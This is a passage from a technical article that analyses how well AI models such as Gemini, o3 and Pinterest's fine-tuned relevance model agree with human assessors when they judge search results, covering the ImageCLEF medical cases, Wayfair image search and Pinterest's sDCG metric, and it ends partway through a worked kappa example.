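The articles and cases come from ImageCLEF, a European evaluation campaign for image search. In one of its medical tasks, each query is a patient case that gives the patient's age, sex, symptoms and test results, such as scans, but no diagnosis. One case is a 56-year-old woman with hepatitis C, abdominal pain and jaundice, whose MRI shows a mass in the liver. A system has to find articles that would help a doctor diagnose the patient.

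Seco de Herrera, Kalpathy–Cramer and colleagues (2013), in *Overview of the ImageCLEF 2013 medical tasks*, report 42 runs from seven groups on 35 cases. Text search gave the best results, and 33 of the runs used only text. Assessors labelled 15,028 case-article pairs from the pool and judged 709 (4.7%) relevant. Pires and colleagues wanted to test newer systems that compare text and images by meaning, but many of the articles these systems found had no label.

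### The four-part prompt

They chose yes/no labels because they doubted that a model's scores would be well calibrated, but they didn't try a graded scale, so their results can't show whether this choice helped. The final version gives Gemini four messages:

1. The instructions name three criteria: whether the article helps to tell possible diagnoses apart, whether it discusses similar cases, findings or treatments, and whether its content is detailed, accurate and applicable to the patient. Gemini should answer 1 if the article could be useful and 0 if it is not useful or Gemini is unsure.
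2. The case follows, with its text and images.
3. Gemini then receives an article that human assessors had accepted for the same case, as an example.
4. The last message contains the article to be judged, with its full text, images and captions, and asks for only a 0 or a 1.

Under the instructions, articles that help with planning treatment count as relevant, although the original task was about diagnosis. Pires and colleagues didn't have the assessors' guidelines and suggest that using them could improve the judge.

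Four versions of the prompt were tried on the 202 test pairs. The disagreement counts in the table are calculated from the kappa values.

| Prompt | Kappa | Disagreements with assessors (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and case together, no example | 0.51 | 49 |
| Instructions in a separate system prompt, no example | 0.52 | 48 |
| Example added, in the same message as the case | 0.58 | 42 |
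| Example in its own message | 0.60 | 40 |

Adding the example made the largest difference. The other two changes affected the result by only one or two pairs, which is too little to support the claim that separating the messages helps. With 202 pairs, a kappa of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.11. The kappa may also be somewhat too high, because Pires and colleagues refined the prompt on the same pairs they used to measure agreement.

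Another problem is that for 10 of the 35 cases, the example article was also in the test set, so the prompt included the answer to one test pair. This was hard to avoid because the test set contained up to three relevant articles per case, and exactly ten cases had three or fewer in the whole pool. Three of those ten had only one, so for these three, the two prompts with an example never tested Gemini on a new relevant article.

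Pires and colleagues found that Gemini had already accepted most of the example articles before it saw them as examples, and that most of the improvement came from other pairs. Even if Gemini got all ten overlapping pairs right, removing them would lower kappa only to about 0.58.

The paper doesn't report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, but they can be calculated for the second-best prompt from its unrounded kappa, 0.5805. With 97 relevant and 105 non-relevant pairs, only one combination of counts gives that value. Gemini accepted 67 of the relevant articles (69%) and 12 of the non-relevant ones (11%). The final prompt, with about two fewer disagreements, probably had similar rates.

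### Strict and lenient cuts

The assessors had three labels. *Overview of the ImageCLEF 2012 medical image retrieval and classification tasks* (Müller, Seco de Herrera and colleagues, 2012) defines the middle one, "partly relevant", to mean that the assessor could not confirm the result's relevance. This label records the assessor's doubt, unlike the middle grade in product search, which usually means a partial match.

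Müller, Kalpathy–Cramer and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the CLEF 2009 medical image retrieval track*, calculated agreement between assessors under both the lenient cut, which counts "partly relevant" as relevant, and the strict cut, which does not. The choice of cut changes how common relevant articles are. Suppose an assessor labels 400 articles and finds 10 relevant, 30 partly relevant and 360 non-relevant. The strict cut gives 10 relevant articles (2.5%), while the lenient cut gives 40 (10%), four times as many from the same labels.

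Gemini was instructed to answer 0 when unsure, which is a strict cut. Pires and colleagues don't state which cut produced the 709 relevant labels in their collection. If it was the lenient one, the assessor may also have doubted some of the roughly 30 relevant test articles that Gemini rejected. A graded prompt with a middle level for doubt would have let them compare Gemini with the assessors under both cuts.

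Assessors can be strict or lenient too. For one image query in 2009, one assessor accepted 342 images and another accepted 7. The organisers excluded the lenient assessor's labels from the official set. They found that the search systems' overall results were similar with strict and lenient assessors, although results for a single query could change.

### Comparison with human agreement

Pires and colleagues report average kappas of 0.14 to 0.67 between human assessors in 2011, and note that Gemini's 0.60 is higher than most human values for this task. Their range appears to mix several years. *Overview of the CLEF 2011 medical image classification and retrieval tasks* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Müller and colleagues, 2011) reports a single average for that year, 0.67, with values from 0.36 to 0.93 on ten queries. It doesn't separate patient cases from ordinary image queries. The 0.14 probably comes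 from 2009, the first year with patient cases, when seven comparisons between assessors gave kappas from −0.25 to 0.56, with an average of 0.15.

The comparison also favours Gemini because its test set was nearly balanced, while relevant items were usually rare in the assessors' pools. Kappa depends on the proportion of relevant items. If Gemini accepted 69% of relevant and 11% of non-relevant articles in the full 2013 pool, where 4.7% are relevant, it would agree with the assessors on 88% of the pairs, but its kappa would be only about 0.30. That is above the 2009 average for patient cases but less than half the 2011 average.

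By the same calculation, Gemini would accept about 14% of the articles in the full pool, three times as many as the assessors, because even a modest error rate on the many non-relevant articles produces many wrong acceptances. On the test pairs, it looked stricter than the assessors, accepting 79 articles where they accepted 97.

Gemini and the assessors also worked from different information. In 2009 and 2011, the organisers told the assessors the patient's diagnosis and, by default, showed them the title and first six images of each article. Gemini received the whole article but not the diagnosis. An assessor could miss a useful passage that Gemini read, so some of the disagreements may be human mistakes. Gemini, in turn, could accept an article about a disease that the assessor knew the patient didn't have.

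### Half a million new labels

After the test, Pires and colleagues had Gemini label the unjudged articles that their search experiments had returned. This raised the share of the collection judged for each case from 0.57% to about 21%.

| | Original labels | Expanded set | Added by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 709 | 5,950 | 5,241 |
| Not relevant | 14,319 | 552,703 | 538,384 |
| Total | 15,028 | 558,653 | 543,625 |
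| Share relevant | 4.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The paper's per-case averages don't match these totals. The paper reports an average of 15,398 new labels per case, with 108 relevant and 15,381 not relevant, but those two numbers add up to 15,489. The totals imply 15,532 new labels per case, with 150 relevant. The difference matters for the relevant labels, since 108 per case would make only 3,780 in all. The calculations below use the totals, which are consistent with each other.

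Gemini accepted only 5,241 articles in total, so even if every one were a mistake, it would have wrongly accepted about 1% of the new non-relevant articles. On the test pairs, it disagreed with the assessors about one time in five. If it had wrongly accepted the new non-relevant articles at that rate, it would have accepted more than 100,000 of them, and about 62,000 even at the 11% rate recovered from kappa.

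Chance can't explain this gap, because 12 wrong acceptances out of 105 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 7% to 19%. The test pairs must have been much harder than the new ones. The non-relevant test articles came from the 2013 pool, so a search system had ranked each one highly for the case, and many probably dealt with a similar disease or organ. The new articles came from much further down the rankings. There were more than 15,000 per case, so most would have had no connection to the patient, and Gemini could reject them easily.

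### Precision when relevant articles are rare

The low rate of wrong acceptances sounds reassuring, but it doesn't show that the new relevant labels are right. Their precision, meaning the share of accepted articles that are truly relevant, is:

precision = (r × t) / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of relevant articles among those judged (the prevalence), t is the share of relevant articles that the judge accepts, and f is the share of non-relevant articles that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The table keeps t at 69% and varies r and f.

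| Share of relevant articles | Precision if f is 11.4% | Precision if f is 1% | Precision if f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48%, as in the test set | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 4.7%, as in the 2013 pool | 23% | 77% | 97% |
| 1% | 6% | 41% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% | 41% |

On the test pairs, 85% of the articles that Gemini accepted were relevant. With the same error rates, only 23% of accepted articles would be relevant in the 2013 pool, and 6% in a set where one article in a hundred is relevant. The false-positive rate has to fall roughly in proportion to prevalence to keep precision the same.

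For the new labels, neither r nor f is known. The false-positive rate is about 0.10% if 90% of the 5,241 new relevant labels are right, and about 0.87% if only 10% are. A test with 105 non-relevant pairs can't distinguish these cases, even if the pairs are drawn at random from the new articles, because the expected number of wrong acceptances is below one in both.

Gemini's labels for patient case 9 give reason for concern. The assessors accepted 3 of the 396 articles in the pool, or less than 1%. Gemini accepted another 923 outside the pool, 18% of all its new relevant labels. If case 9 had about the average number of new labels, Gemini accepted around 6% of the new articles it judged for that case. Relevant articles should be rarer outside the pool than inside it, because the pool contains the articles that search systems ranked highest. Gemini probably applied a broader standard than the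 assessors, although the assessors may have been unusually strict or the 2013 systems may have missed a large group of useful articles.

Such labels can greatly change a system's score. A system that ranks the three articles originally labeled relevant to case 9 in the top three places has an average precision of 1 under the human labels. Its average precision falls to 3/926, or about 0.003, under the expanded labels if it finds none of the other 923 relevant articles. Gemini assigned 88% of the relevant labels in the expanded collection, so scores such as average precision and recall depend mainly on its labels.

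### A sample that would measure the errors

Pires and colleagues could estimate Gemini's precision by having clinicians label a random sample of the 5,241 articles it accepted. With 400 articles, the margin of error would be at most about 5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 from all the new labels would be far less useful because it would contain only about four accepted articles. The clinicians shouldn't see Gemini's labels, and the sample should include some rejected articles so they can't assume Gemini accepted everything they see. They should also use the original guidelines and choose a strict or lenient cutoff beforehand.

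Results for each patient case would also matter, since a few broad cases can dominate the average. A team could sample a fixed number of the articles Gemini accepted for each case, then weight each case's results by the total number accepted for that case. The same human labels could also help correct the scores of search systems.

Finding the relevant articles that Gemini missed is harder. If clinicians checked 1,000 random articles from the 538,384 that Gemini rejected and found none relevant, as many as 0.3% of the rejected articles could still be relevant. That would be about 1,600 missed articles, nearly a third of the number Gemini accepted. Checking more of the rejected articles that search systems rank highly would be more efficient, as long as the analysis accounts for the uneven sampling.

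The rejected group also includes 1,195 articles that Gemini never judged because Google's safety filter blocked the requests. Pires and colleagues recorded them as not relevant. These articles make up only 0.2% of the new labels, but if many of them are relevant, a system that finds them loses credit. Leaving them unlabelled would have let a person judge them later.

A cheaper check would be to have Gemini judge all 15,028 pairs that the assessors have already labelled. This would add less than 3% to the number of decisions it made for the expansion. If the 11% false-positive rate holds across the pool, Gemini should wrongly accept about 1,600 articles and correctly accept about 490. The check would test Gemini on the difficult articles near the top of the rankings, where errors have the greatest effect on a system's score. It would not measure precision among the new articles, which are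 mostly easier to reject and contain an unknown share of relevant ones.

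## Five-level ratings at Wayfair and Pinterest

Pires and colleagues used yes/no answers from Gemini, which set a single fixed cutoff between relevant and irrelevant articles. Wayfair, an online shop for furniture and household goods, and Pinterest, where people search for and save images, collect ratings on five levels instead. Wayfair later converts these ratings to yes/no labels. Pinterest combines them into a score for each page of results, so it has to decide how much weight to give each level.

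### Two ratings and a check between them

At Wayfair the query is a photograph. A customer might upload a picture of a cream sofa, and the system returns products that look like it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Purchase*, describe a judge that compares the object in the photograph with one returned product. They use an existing model, which they don't name, without training it on human ratings. It works in three steps:

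1. It rates category relevance on three levels. The prompt tells it to accept closely related categories but to penalise products with a different function. A loveseat is acceptable for a straight sofa, for example, but an L-shaped sectional isn't.
2. It rates visual similarity on five levels, from "extremely similar" to "extremely different", using details such as colour and material.
3. It checks the two ratings for conflicts that the prompt defines in advance, such as a product that is extremely similar but belongs to an irrelevant category. If it finds one, it revises its ratings.

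The third step happens in the model's internal reasoning and the output doesn't show it, so nobody can count how often it changes a rating. Lyu and colleagues call the two ratings in the example logically inconsistent, which is debatable because a low bench can look very much like a coffee table. Forcing the ratings to agree could hide such cases.

The judge rated almost all visually similar products as relevant too. For Wayfair's new search system, it rated 59.3% of the top results visually similar and 58.9% both similar and relevant, so fewer than 1% of the similar products failed on category. The check may have contributed to this, but Lyu and colleagues don't report results without it.

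### The test on 255 pairs

Human experts rated about 1,000 photograph-product pairs. The set emphasised difficult cases, in which the shop might not stock the exact item. Lyu and colleagues report agreement for 255 pairs that involve the main object in the photograph.

| Measure | Category relevance, three levels | Visual similarity, five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.811 | 0.894 |
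| Mean absolute error, in levels | 0.173 | 0.251 |
| F1, after conversion to yes/no | 0.928 | 0.955 |
| Matthews correlation, after conversion to yes/no | 0.781 | 0.878 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's rating and the human one. If the human ratings were whole numbers, the judge's category ratings were off by 44 levels in total, so it matched the experts on at least 211 of the 255 pairs (83%). Under the same assumption, its similarity ratings were off by 64 levels, so it matched them on at least 191 pairs (75%). Similarity has both the larger error and the higher kappa, partly because its scale is longer. The similarity error of 0.251 is about 6% of the distance between the ends of its five-level scale, while the category error of 0.173 is about 9% of that distance on a three-level scale.

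The last two rows require yes/no labels. In the formulas below, TP is the number of pairs that both the human and the judge accept, TN the number that both reject, FP the number that only the judge accepts, and FN the number that only the human accepts:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and ranges from 0 to 1. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer the MCC because F1 ignores true negatives (TN) and can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. The MCC equals Cohen's kappa when the judge and the human accept the same number of items. Otherwise, it is a little higher than kappa if agreement is better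 than chance.

Together, F1 and MCC indicate roughly how common acceptable products were in the test. If the judge made as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections, about two thirds of the pairs were relevant by the experts' ratings, and slightly fewer were similar. A judge that accepted everything would then have an F1 of about 0.8 and an MCC of 0. The MCC values of 0.781 and 0.878 are therefore better evidence for Wayfair's judge than the F1 values above 0.9.

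### Yes/no labels that the model never gave

Lyu and colleagues converted the ratings from Wayfair's judge and from the experts into binary labels, "relevant" or "not relevant" and "similar" or "not similar", and calculated F1 and MCC from these. They never asked the judge a yes/no question, so the scores don't measure how reliable its direct yes/no answers would be. In the text experiments, direct answers differed from converted grades.

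Again assuming balanced errors, the judge and the experts fell on opposite sides of the cut for about 25 pairs on category and 15 on similarity. If most of the original disagreements were by one level, the cut removed roughly 50 of the 64 on similarity. Only one of the four steps between levels on the five-level similarity scale crosses the cut, compared with one of two on the three-level category scale, which helps explain why similarity has the higher F1.

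Lyu and colleagues don't state where they placed either cutoff. On the similarity scale, "similar" could mean only the top level, the top two or the top three. They also don't state how many experts rated each pair or how often the experts agreed with each other, so readers can't compare the kappa of 0.894 with agreement between experts. Another retailer repeating the test would have to guess these details and the model.

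### From the judge's scores to customers

Lyu and colleagues then had the judge compare Wayfair's new system with its old one and with Google Lens on 1,000 images. The table covers the first six results.

| System | Relevant | Visually similar | nDCG@6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 92.9% | 51.1% | 0.926 |
| Old system | 82.1% | 38.2% | 0.932 |
| Google Lens | 76.7% | 31.4% | 0.928 |

The new system returned far more similar products but had the lowest nDCG. For the first result alone, nDCG is 1.000 for all three systems, as it would be if the ideal order came from each system's own results, because a single product is always in the best possible order. In that case, nDCG measures only whether a system puts its better results first, regardless of how good they are.

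The shares of relevant and similar products don't have this problem, but they depend on the unpublished cutoffs. A stricter cutoff would lower the 51.1% and could change the gap between the systems.

Lyu and colleagues write that their offline scores "strongly correlate" with customer behaviour, but they give no correlation coefficient. Their evidence is that customers opened product pages more often after the new system replaced the old one. The rate rose from 46% to 61.8% in photo search, and from 42% to 46% in a tool that recommends products resembling those in a room scene. Add-to-cart and purchase rates stayed about the same.

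A comparison of two systems can't establish a correlation, since any score that rose along with page views would fit equally well. Other changes at the shop between the two periods could also have affected the rates. The judge's similarity score for the first six results rose by about a third. Page views rose by about as much in photo search, but by only about a tenth in the recommendation tool. Wayfair also estimated that a new feature for browsing room scenes raised a profit measure by 3.86%, but the feature had no earlier version, so the gain doesn't test whether higher scores from the judge lead to better results.

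Scores from many versions of the search system, each tested on randomly chosen customers, would be much stronger evidence. Pinterest runs such experiments, but it uses its judge to measure relevance rather than to predict clicks.

### Pinterest's judge of captions and text

Items on Pinterest are called Pins. Each has an image or a video, and often a title, a description and a link to a web page. Wang, Narayanan S and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models*, give the guidelines for rating a Pin against a query:

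| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Matches the query exactly or is directly associated with it |
| 4 | Close match or possible substitute, with slight mismatches |
| 3 | Related, but matches only in part and misses the specific intent |
| 2 | Fits the general category but not the purpose |
| 1 | Has nothing to do with the query and may annoy the user |

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that assigns these levels from text alone, without the image. The model is XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual model that Pinterest trained further on about 2.6 million human labels. It estimates a probability for each of the five levels and picks the most probable one. It can label 150,000 pairs in half an hour on one graphics processor. An alternative based on Llama-3-8B was slightly more accurate but took six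 times as long.

The judge receives a caption generated by another model, BLIP, instead of the image. It also receives the Pin's title and description, the linked page's title and description, the names of collections where users have saved the Pin, and past queries that led many users to engage with it.

In the 2024 paper, human assessors found 88% of a sample of 10,000 captions to be both well written and relevant to the image. A similar text model given only the captions was 45.7% accurate on the five levels. Adding titles and descriptions raised this to 56.1%, and adding all the other text raised it to 58.0%. Every combination included captions, so the test doesn't measure how much accuracy the judge would lose without them.

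The past queries are a more questionable input because they come from clicks and saves, and Pinterest measures relevance partly to catch ranking changes that win clicks by showing unsuitable Pins. In a later paper, Wang and colleagues answer that the queries are combined across all users, so they work as a description of the content. That is reasonable for a Pin that many people found with accurate queries, but a popular Pin that often attracts people searching for something else could still get too high a rating.

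### Agreement on labels and on queries

In the 2025 test, the judge matched the human annotators' level for 73.7% of pairs and was within one level for 91.7%. For comparison, the 2024 paper puts a single human rater's accuracy at about 70%, which is why Pinterest combined three people's ratings for its training data at that time.

Exact agreement depends heavily on the mix of grades. The same type of model reached only 58.8% in 2024, when it had fewer training labels. Pinterest had also balanced the data across the five levels, which makes chance matches rarer. The image-reading judge of 2026 was within one level of the human rating on 94.2% of labels, but its weighted kappa was only about 0.5, which suggests that most labels are at or near one level. Wayfair's judge may have matched people on only about three quarters of its similarity ratings, but its kappa was 0.894, probably because its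 test pairs were spread more widely over the scale.

Pinterest combines the labels for a query's first 25 results into a score called sDCG, a variant of nDCG. Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test whether the judge's labels and the human labels put the queries in the same order, from best results to worst. Most other studies of relevance labels use tau to compare rankings of search systems instead.

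| Queries | United States | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.652 | 0.483 | 0.470 |
| Head (most popular) | 0.539 | 0.289 | 0.401 |
| Torso | 0.600 | 0.353 | 0.368 |
| Tail | 0.595 | 0.531 | 0.408 |
| Single (fewer than 10 searches) | 0.620 | 0.572 | 0.493 |

A tau of 0.652 means that about one in six pairs of queries is in the wrong order. For the most popular French queries, the share is more than one in three. Most of the training labels were for English queries, which probably explains much of the gap between countries.

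The low tau for popular queries is less worrying than it looks, because their errors in sDCG were small. In the United States, 80% of these errors were between −0.020 and 0.043, compared with −0.068 to 0.075 for the rarest queries, which had a higher tau. Popular queries probably have good results almost everywhere, so their scores are close together and a small error is enough to change the order.

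The judge's scores were slightly too high on average, by 0.005 in the United States and about 0.02 in France and Germany. A constant error cancels out in an A/B experiment, which shows two versions of the search system to different groups of users, because Pinterest subtracts one version's score from the other's. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for the 2026 judge, whose scores for American queries were 0.021 too high on average, while the average error in the difference between two versions was 0.000.

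In the same test, the picture mattered little for this purpose. With the image-reading judge, 80% of the errors in the difference were within ±0.013, compared with ±0.015 for a text model on the same data. Tau was 0.534 for the image-reading judge and 0.490 for the text model. Both are below the 0.652 from 2025, another sign that agreement figures from different query samples can't be compared directly.

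### Detecting smaller changes

Most ranking changes affect relevance only slightly. The smallest change that an experiment can reliably detect, called the minimum detectable effect (MDE), depends on the number of queries n, the average score μ and the spread of scores between queries, σ:

MDE = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) / μ

The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the change in a test at the usual 5% significance level. Pinterest's minimum detectable effect (MDE) was typically 1.3% to 1.5% with human labels and 0.25% or less after the switch to model labels.

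This was possible mainly because the judge is cheap. An experiment with 5,000 queries and two groups, each with 25 results for each query, can need up to 250,000 labels. At the prices in the 2026 paper, these would cost about $25,000 from people and about $5 from the image-reading judge.

Pinterest also changed how it picks queries. It used to draw them at random, so one sample could contain more fashion queries than the next, and results for some subjects are much better than for others. It now divides queries into groups, or strata, by subject and popularity, and draws a planned number from each. Differences between the groups then no longer add to the random error:

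variance with random sampling = variance within groups + variance between groups

variance with stratified sampling = variance within groups

| Sampling and analysis | Queries | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0.184 |
| Stratified | 2,000 | 0.096 |
| Stratified, but analysed as if random | 5,000 | 0.094 |
| Stratified | 5,000 | 0.061 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the improvement to stratification, but their table doesn't separate its effect from that of the larger sample well enough to support this. Stratification clearly matters, since with 2,000 queries in both cases it reduced σ by 48%, which makes the MDE 1.9 times smaller. (The paper prints 52%, which is the share of σ that remained.) Going from 2,000 to 5,000 queries makes the MDE another 2.5 times smaller, because n is larger and σ falls again. A larger sample may allow finer groups, but the paper doesn't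 explain this second fall in σ.

Together, the two steps make the MDE 4.8 times smaller, a little less than the published improvement of at least five times. Even with the highest possible average score of 1, the formula gives an MDE of 1.6% for the first row and 0.34% for the last, so the published MDEs must also reflect something the formula ignores, such as Pinterest's use of the same queries in both groups.

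The MDE covers only random error. If the judge systematically scores one version of the search system too high, more queries would make the wrong answer look more certain. An MDE of 0.25% corresponds to a change in sDCG of at most 0.0025, since the score can't exceed 1. In the 2026 test, the average error in the difference between versions was −0.002 for French queries and −0.004 for German ones. These averages also have random error, and the paper doesn't give the number of queries behind them. But if they are typical, an experiment in Germany could find a change that comes entirely from the judge's error.

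### Human labels for changes to the ranking model

Pinterest still uses human labels for one type of experiment, those that change the relevance ranking model, despite the small average errors. Wang and colleagues write in a footnote to the 2025 paper that they do this "in order to avoid potential bias".

The concern arises because Pinterest's judge and ranking model have much of their training in common. According to Wang and colleagues in 2024, a large relevance model with the same design as the judge labels millions of past search results. A smaller, faster model learns from 30 million of these labels and helps to order results on the live site.

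If the large model wrongly labels Pins with a certain word in the caption as relevant to a query, the small model can learn to rank them higher. A judge that makes the same error would then give the new version a higher score. Subtracting the old version's score doesn't remove this error, because it mainly affects the new version. The risk is smaller for changes not directly connected to the judge's labels, such as those to page layout or click prediction.

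Pinterest relied on human assessors to evaluate the ranking model it introduced in 2024. They compared results for 300 queries with and without the model and found that it improved nDCG over the first 20 results by 2.18%. The 2026 paper doesn't repeat the exception or state whether Pinterest has dropped it.

### Why the worst page scores 0.2

sDCG discounts results by position as nDCG does, but divides by the total for a page of perfect results. With l(k) as the level of the result at position k:

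sDCG(K) = [Σ l(k) / log₂(1 + k)] / [Σ 5 / log₂(1 + k)], summed from k = 1 to K

Pinterest uses K = 25. The denominator assumes an unlimited supply of level 5 Pins for every query. A page of weak results therefore gets a low score even if the results are in the best possible order, which avoids the problem with Wayfair's nDCG. However, a query with few good Pins can never score 1. This matters less in an A/B experiment, where both versions usually search the same Pins.

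If every result on a page is at level 1, the numerator is Σ 1 / log₂(1 + k) and the denominator is five times as large, so the page scores 0.2. The position weights cancel, so the score is the same for any K. Pages made up only of level 2, 3, 4 or 5 results score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, respectively.

Pinterest's formula from 2024 gave the five levels the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the worst page scored 0. The two scores are related by:

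sDCG = 0.2 + 0.8 × score from 2024

Systems always rank in the same order by their averages under the two formulas. A higher starting point can affect ordinary nDCG, whose ideal order differs between queries, but the effect is small. *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, by Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues, reports simulations in which adding 1 to every grade barely changed the order of systems (tau of 0.989).

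Percentage improvements, however, depend on the formula. Going from a page of level 2 results to a page of level 3 results is a 50% improvement in sDCG (0.4 to 0.6) but a 100% improvement with the older formula (0.25 to 0.5). The 2.18% improvement from 2024 would be about 1.7% in sDCG if the older score started at 0.8. Comparisons between Pinterest's reports from different years, or between its MDE and another company's, need to account for this difference.

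The starting point also matters if some pages have fewer than 25 results. An empty position would presumably add nothing to the numerator, while a highly irrelevant Pin adds 1 divided by its position discount. A system could then raise its score by filling short pages with highly irrelevant Pins. Giving level 1 a value of 0, as in 2024, would remove this gain. The papers don't describe how Pinterest handles short pages.

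### Equal steps and match rates

sDCG also treats the steps between levels as equal. At the same position, moving from level 1 to level 2 adds as much as moving from level 4 to level 5. Under the guidelines, the first of these replaces a Pin that has nothing to do with the query with one from the right category that still doesn't serve the user's purpose. The user may gain little from it. The step from 3 to 4, from a partial match to a close match or substitute, could well be worth more than either.

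Measurement theorists have long disagreed about whether a scale may be turned into numbers like this. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, argues that it may if there is an outside reason for each number. In his example, a university converts professors' ranks into salaries. The steps are unequal, but the average is meaningful because the university pays these amounts. For relevance, the outside reason would be how useful each level is to a searcher. The Pinterest papers don't give such a reason for spacing their levels equally.

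Some evidence supports equal steps between grades. Maddalena and colleagues asked paid online workers to rate the relevance of news documents using any positive number, with a document twice as relevant getting a number twice as large. They compared more than 50,000 of these ratings with expert grades on four levels. Equal steps matched the typical worker's ratings fairly closely, and better than steps that double in size. But individuals differed so much that no single set of values fitted them well. The study also didn't allow a rating of 0, so its results can't show whether an irrelevant item should get any credit.

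Unequal steps change nothing if a new system only moves results up the scale, or only down. Any set of rising values will then show the change in the right direction. The spacing matters when some results get better and others get worse. Take two invented pages of four results each, one with four partial matches and the other with two close matches followed by two useless results:

| Scoring rule | Levels 3, 3, 3, 3 | Levels 4, 4, 1, 1 |
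|---|---|---|
| sDCG | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Same formula with values 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Match rate, level 4 or higher | 0% | 50% |
| Match rate, level 3 or higher | 100% | 50% |

sDCG slightly favours the first page. A user who wants one good result would probably prefer the second, which wins clearly with values that grow faster. In the simulations by Maddalena and colleagues, switching from equal to doubling steps gave a tau of 0.870 between the two rankings of systems, and only 42% overlap between the groups of best systems.

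A match rate, the share of results at or above a chosen level, has the same problem because it also assigns values to the levels, and more extreme ones. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) writes yes/no relevance as a gain of 1 at or above a threshold and 0 below it. Only the step across the threshold adds value, which is why the two match rates in the table favour opposite pages.

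The match rate also discards information that sDCG keeps. With the cut at level 4, a page of four partial matches and a page of four useless results both have a match rate of 0%, but their sDCG is 0.60 and 0.20, respectively. Pages rated 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 5, 5 both have a match rate of 50%, although the second makes the user scroll past two useless results. Their sDCG is 0.58 and 0.49, respectively.

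In return, a match rate is easier to explain. A shop manager can understand "half of the results suit the query", but not an sDCG of 0.58. A judge's errors also affect the two metrics differently. On a page of 25 results, an error of one level changes sDCG by about 0.025 in the first position and 0.005 in the last. The same error changes the match rate by 0.04 if it crosses the cut, and otherwise not at all. Pinterest's 2025 judge was off by one level in 18% of its ratings. If most of these errors were between levels 4 and 5, they would barely affect a match rate with the cut at level 4. If most were between levels 3 and 4, they would affect the match rate more than sDCG.

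A company that has stored the grades can calculate both scores and try several sets of gain values to see whether its conclusion depends on them. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* suggests setting each level's gain to the probability that a random user would find an item at that level relevant. Pinterest could estimate that probability from Pins that several people have rated, by checking how often a Pin that one person rates 3 gets a 4 or 5 from another.

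## Captions and images: match decisions by o3 against three human annotators

The judges at Wayfair and Pinterest rate each result on a scale. In October 2026, Beňová and colleagues instead tested whether OpenAI's o3 can decide if a caption matches an image and, if it doesn't, which part of the caption is wrong. Three people labelled many of the same pairs, so the study also allows a comparison of o3's agreement with single annotators and its agreement with their majority vote.

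### Ten candidates and four labels

The images and captions come from two datasets, SVO-Probes and COCO. SVO-Probes tests whether models notice small differences between scenes by pairing each caption with a matching image and another in which the subject, verb or object is different. COCO is a widely used collection of photographs with about five captions each.

Beňová and colleagues turned the SVO-Probes and COCO datasets into search tasks. Six retrieval models, including CLIP and two models based on Alibaba's Qwen, searched for images that fit 100 captions and for captions that fit 100 images. Pooling the top ten results from every model gave 3,714 pairs in each direction on SVO-Probes and 6,562 pairs in total on COCO.

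A caption-image pair is correct if the caption could fully describe the image. Otherwise, the annotator records an error in the subject, verb or object. On SVO-Probes, one author (the "expert" in the paper) and two volunteers labelled the captions that four of the models returned for image queries. The expert labelled the remaining SVO-Probes results alone.

The judge chose from the same four labels. On SVO-Probes, each prompt contained a query and ten candidates, and o3 labeled each one. On COCO, each prompt contained all the pooled candidates for a query, about 33 on average, and the whole job cost about $6. Labels given this way may depend on the order of the candidates, which the study didn't test.

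Beňová and colleagues merged the three kinds of error into "wrong" to get yes/no labels. This doesn't require choosing a threshold, as converting grades would. They didn't ask o3 for a plain yes or no, so it is unknown whether having to name the error changed its decisions.

### One annotator or a majority vote

| Judge | Reference | Kappa, correct or wrong | Kappa, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
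| o3, image queries | Majority of three annotators | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| o3, image queries | Each annotator separately | 0.57–0.61 | not reported |
| Annotators, image queries | Each other | 0.64–0.68 | not reported |
| o3, caption queries | Expert | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, image queries | Majority of three annotators | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, caption queries | Expert | 0.51 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o did worse mostly because it missed correct candidates. For image queries, it accepted 66% of the captions that most annotators accepted, compared with 80% for o3. It also failed to return a usable label for 7–14% of the candidates, compared with 1–4% for o3. The kappas exclude candidates without a usable label.

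Agreement on the four labels is lower, and most disagreements are about whether the error is in the verb or the object. Some of these may be unavoidable. If a search for "a man rides a horse" returns a picture of a man washing a car, both the verb and the object are wrong, so two careful people could choose different labels.

The kappa of 0.65 between o3 and the majority looks as good as the agreement between people, but the comparison flatters o3, as a similar one flattered Zalando's judge, because a majority vote removes mistakes that only one annotator made. Suppose that half of the pairs match, that each annotator is right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent:

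- Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Their kappa is 0.64.
- The majority of three is right for 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of pairs.
- A judge that is also right 90% of the time agrees with this majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8% of pairs. Its kappa is 0.76.

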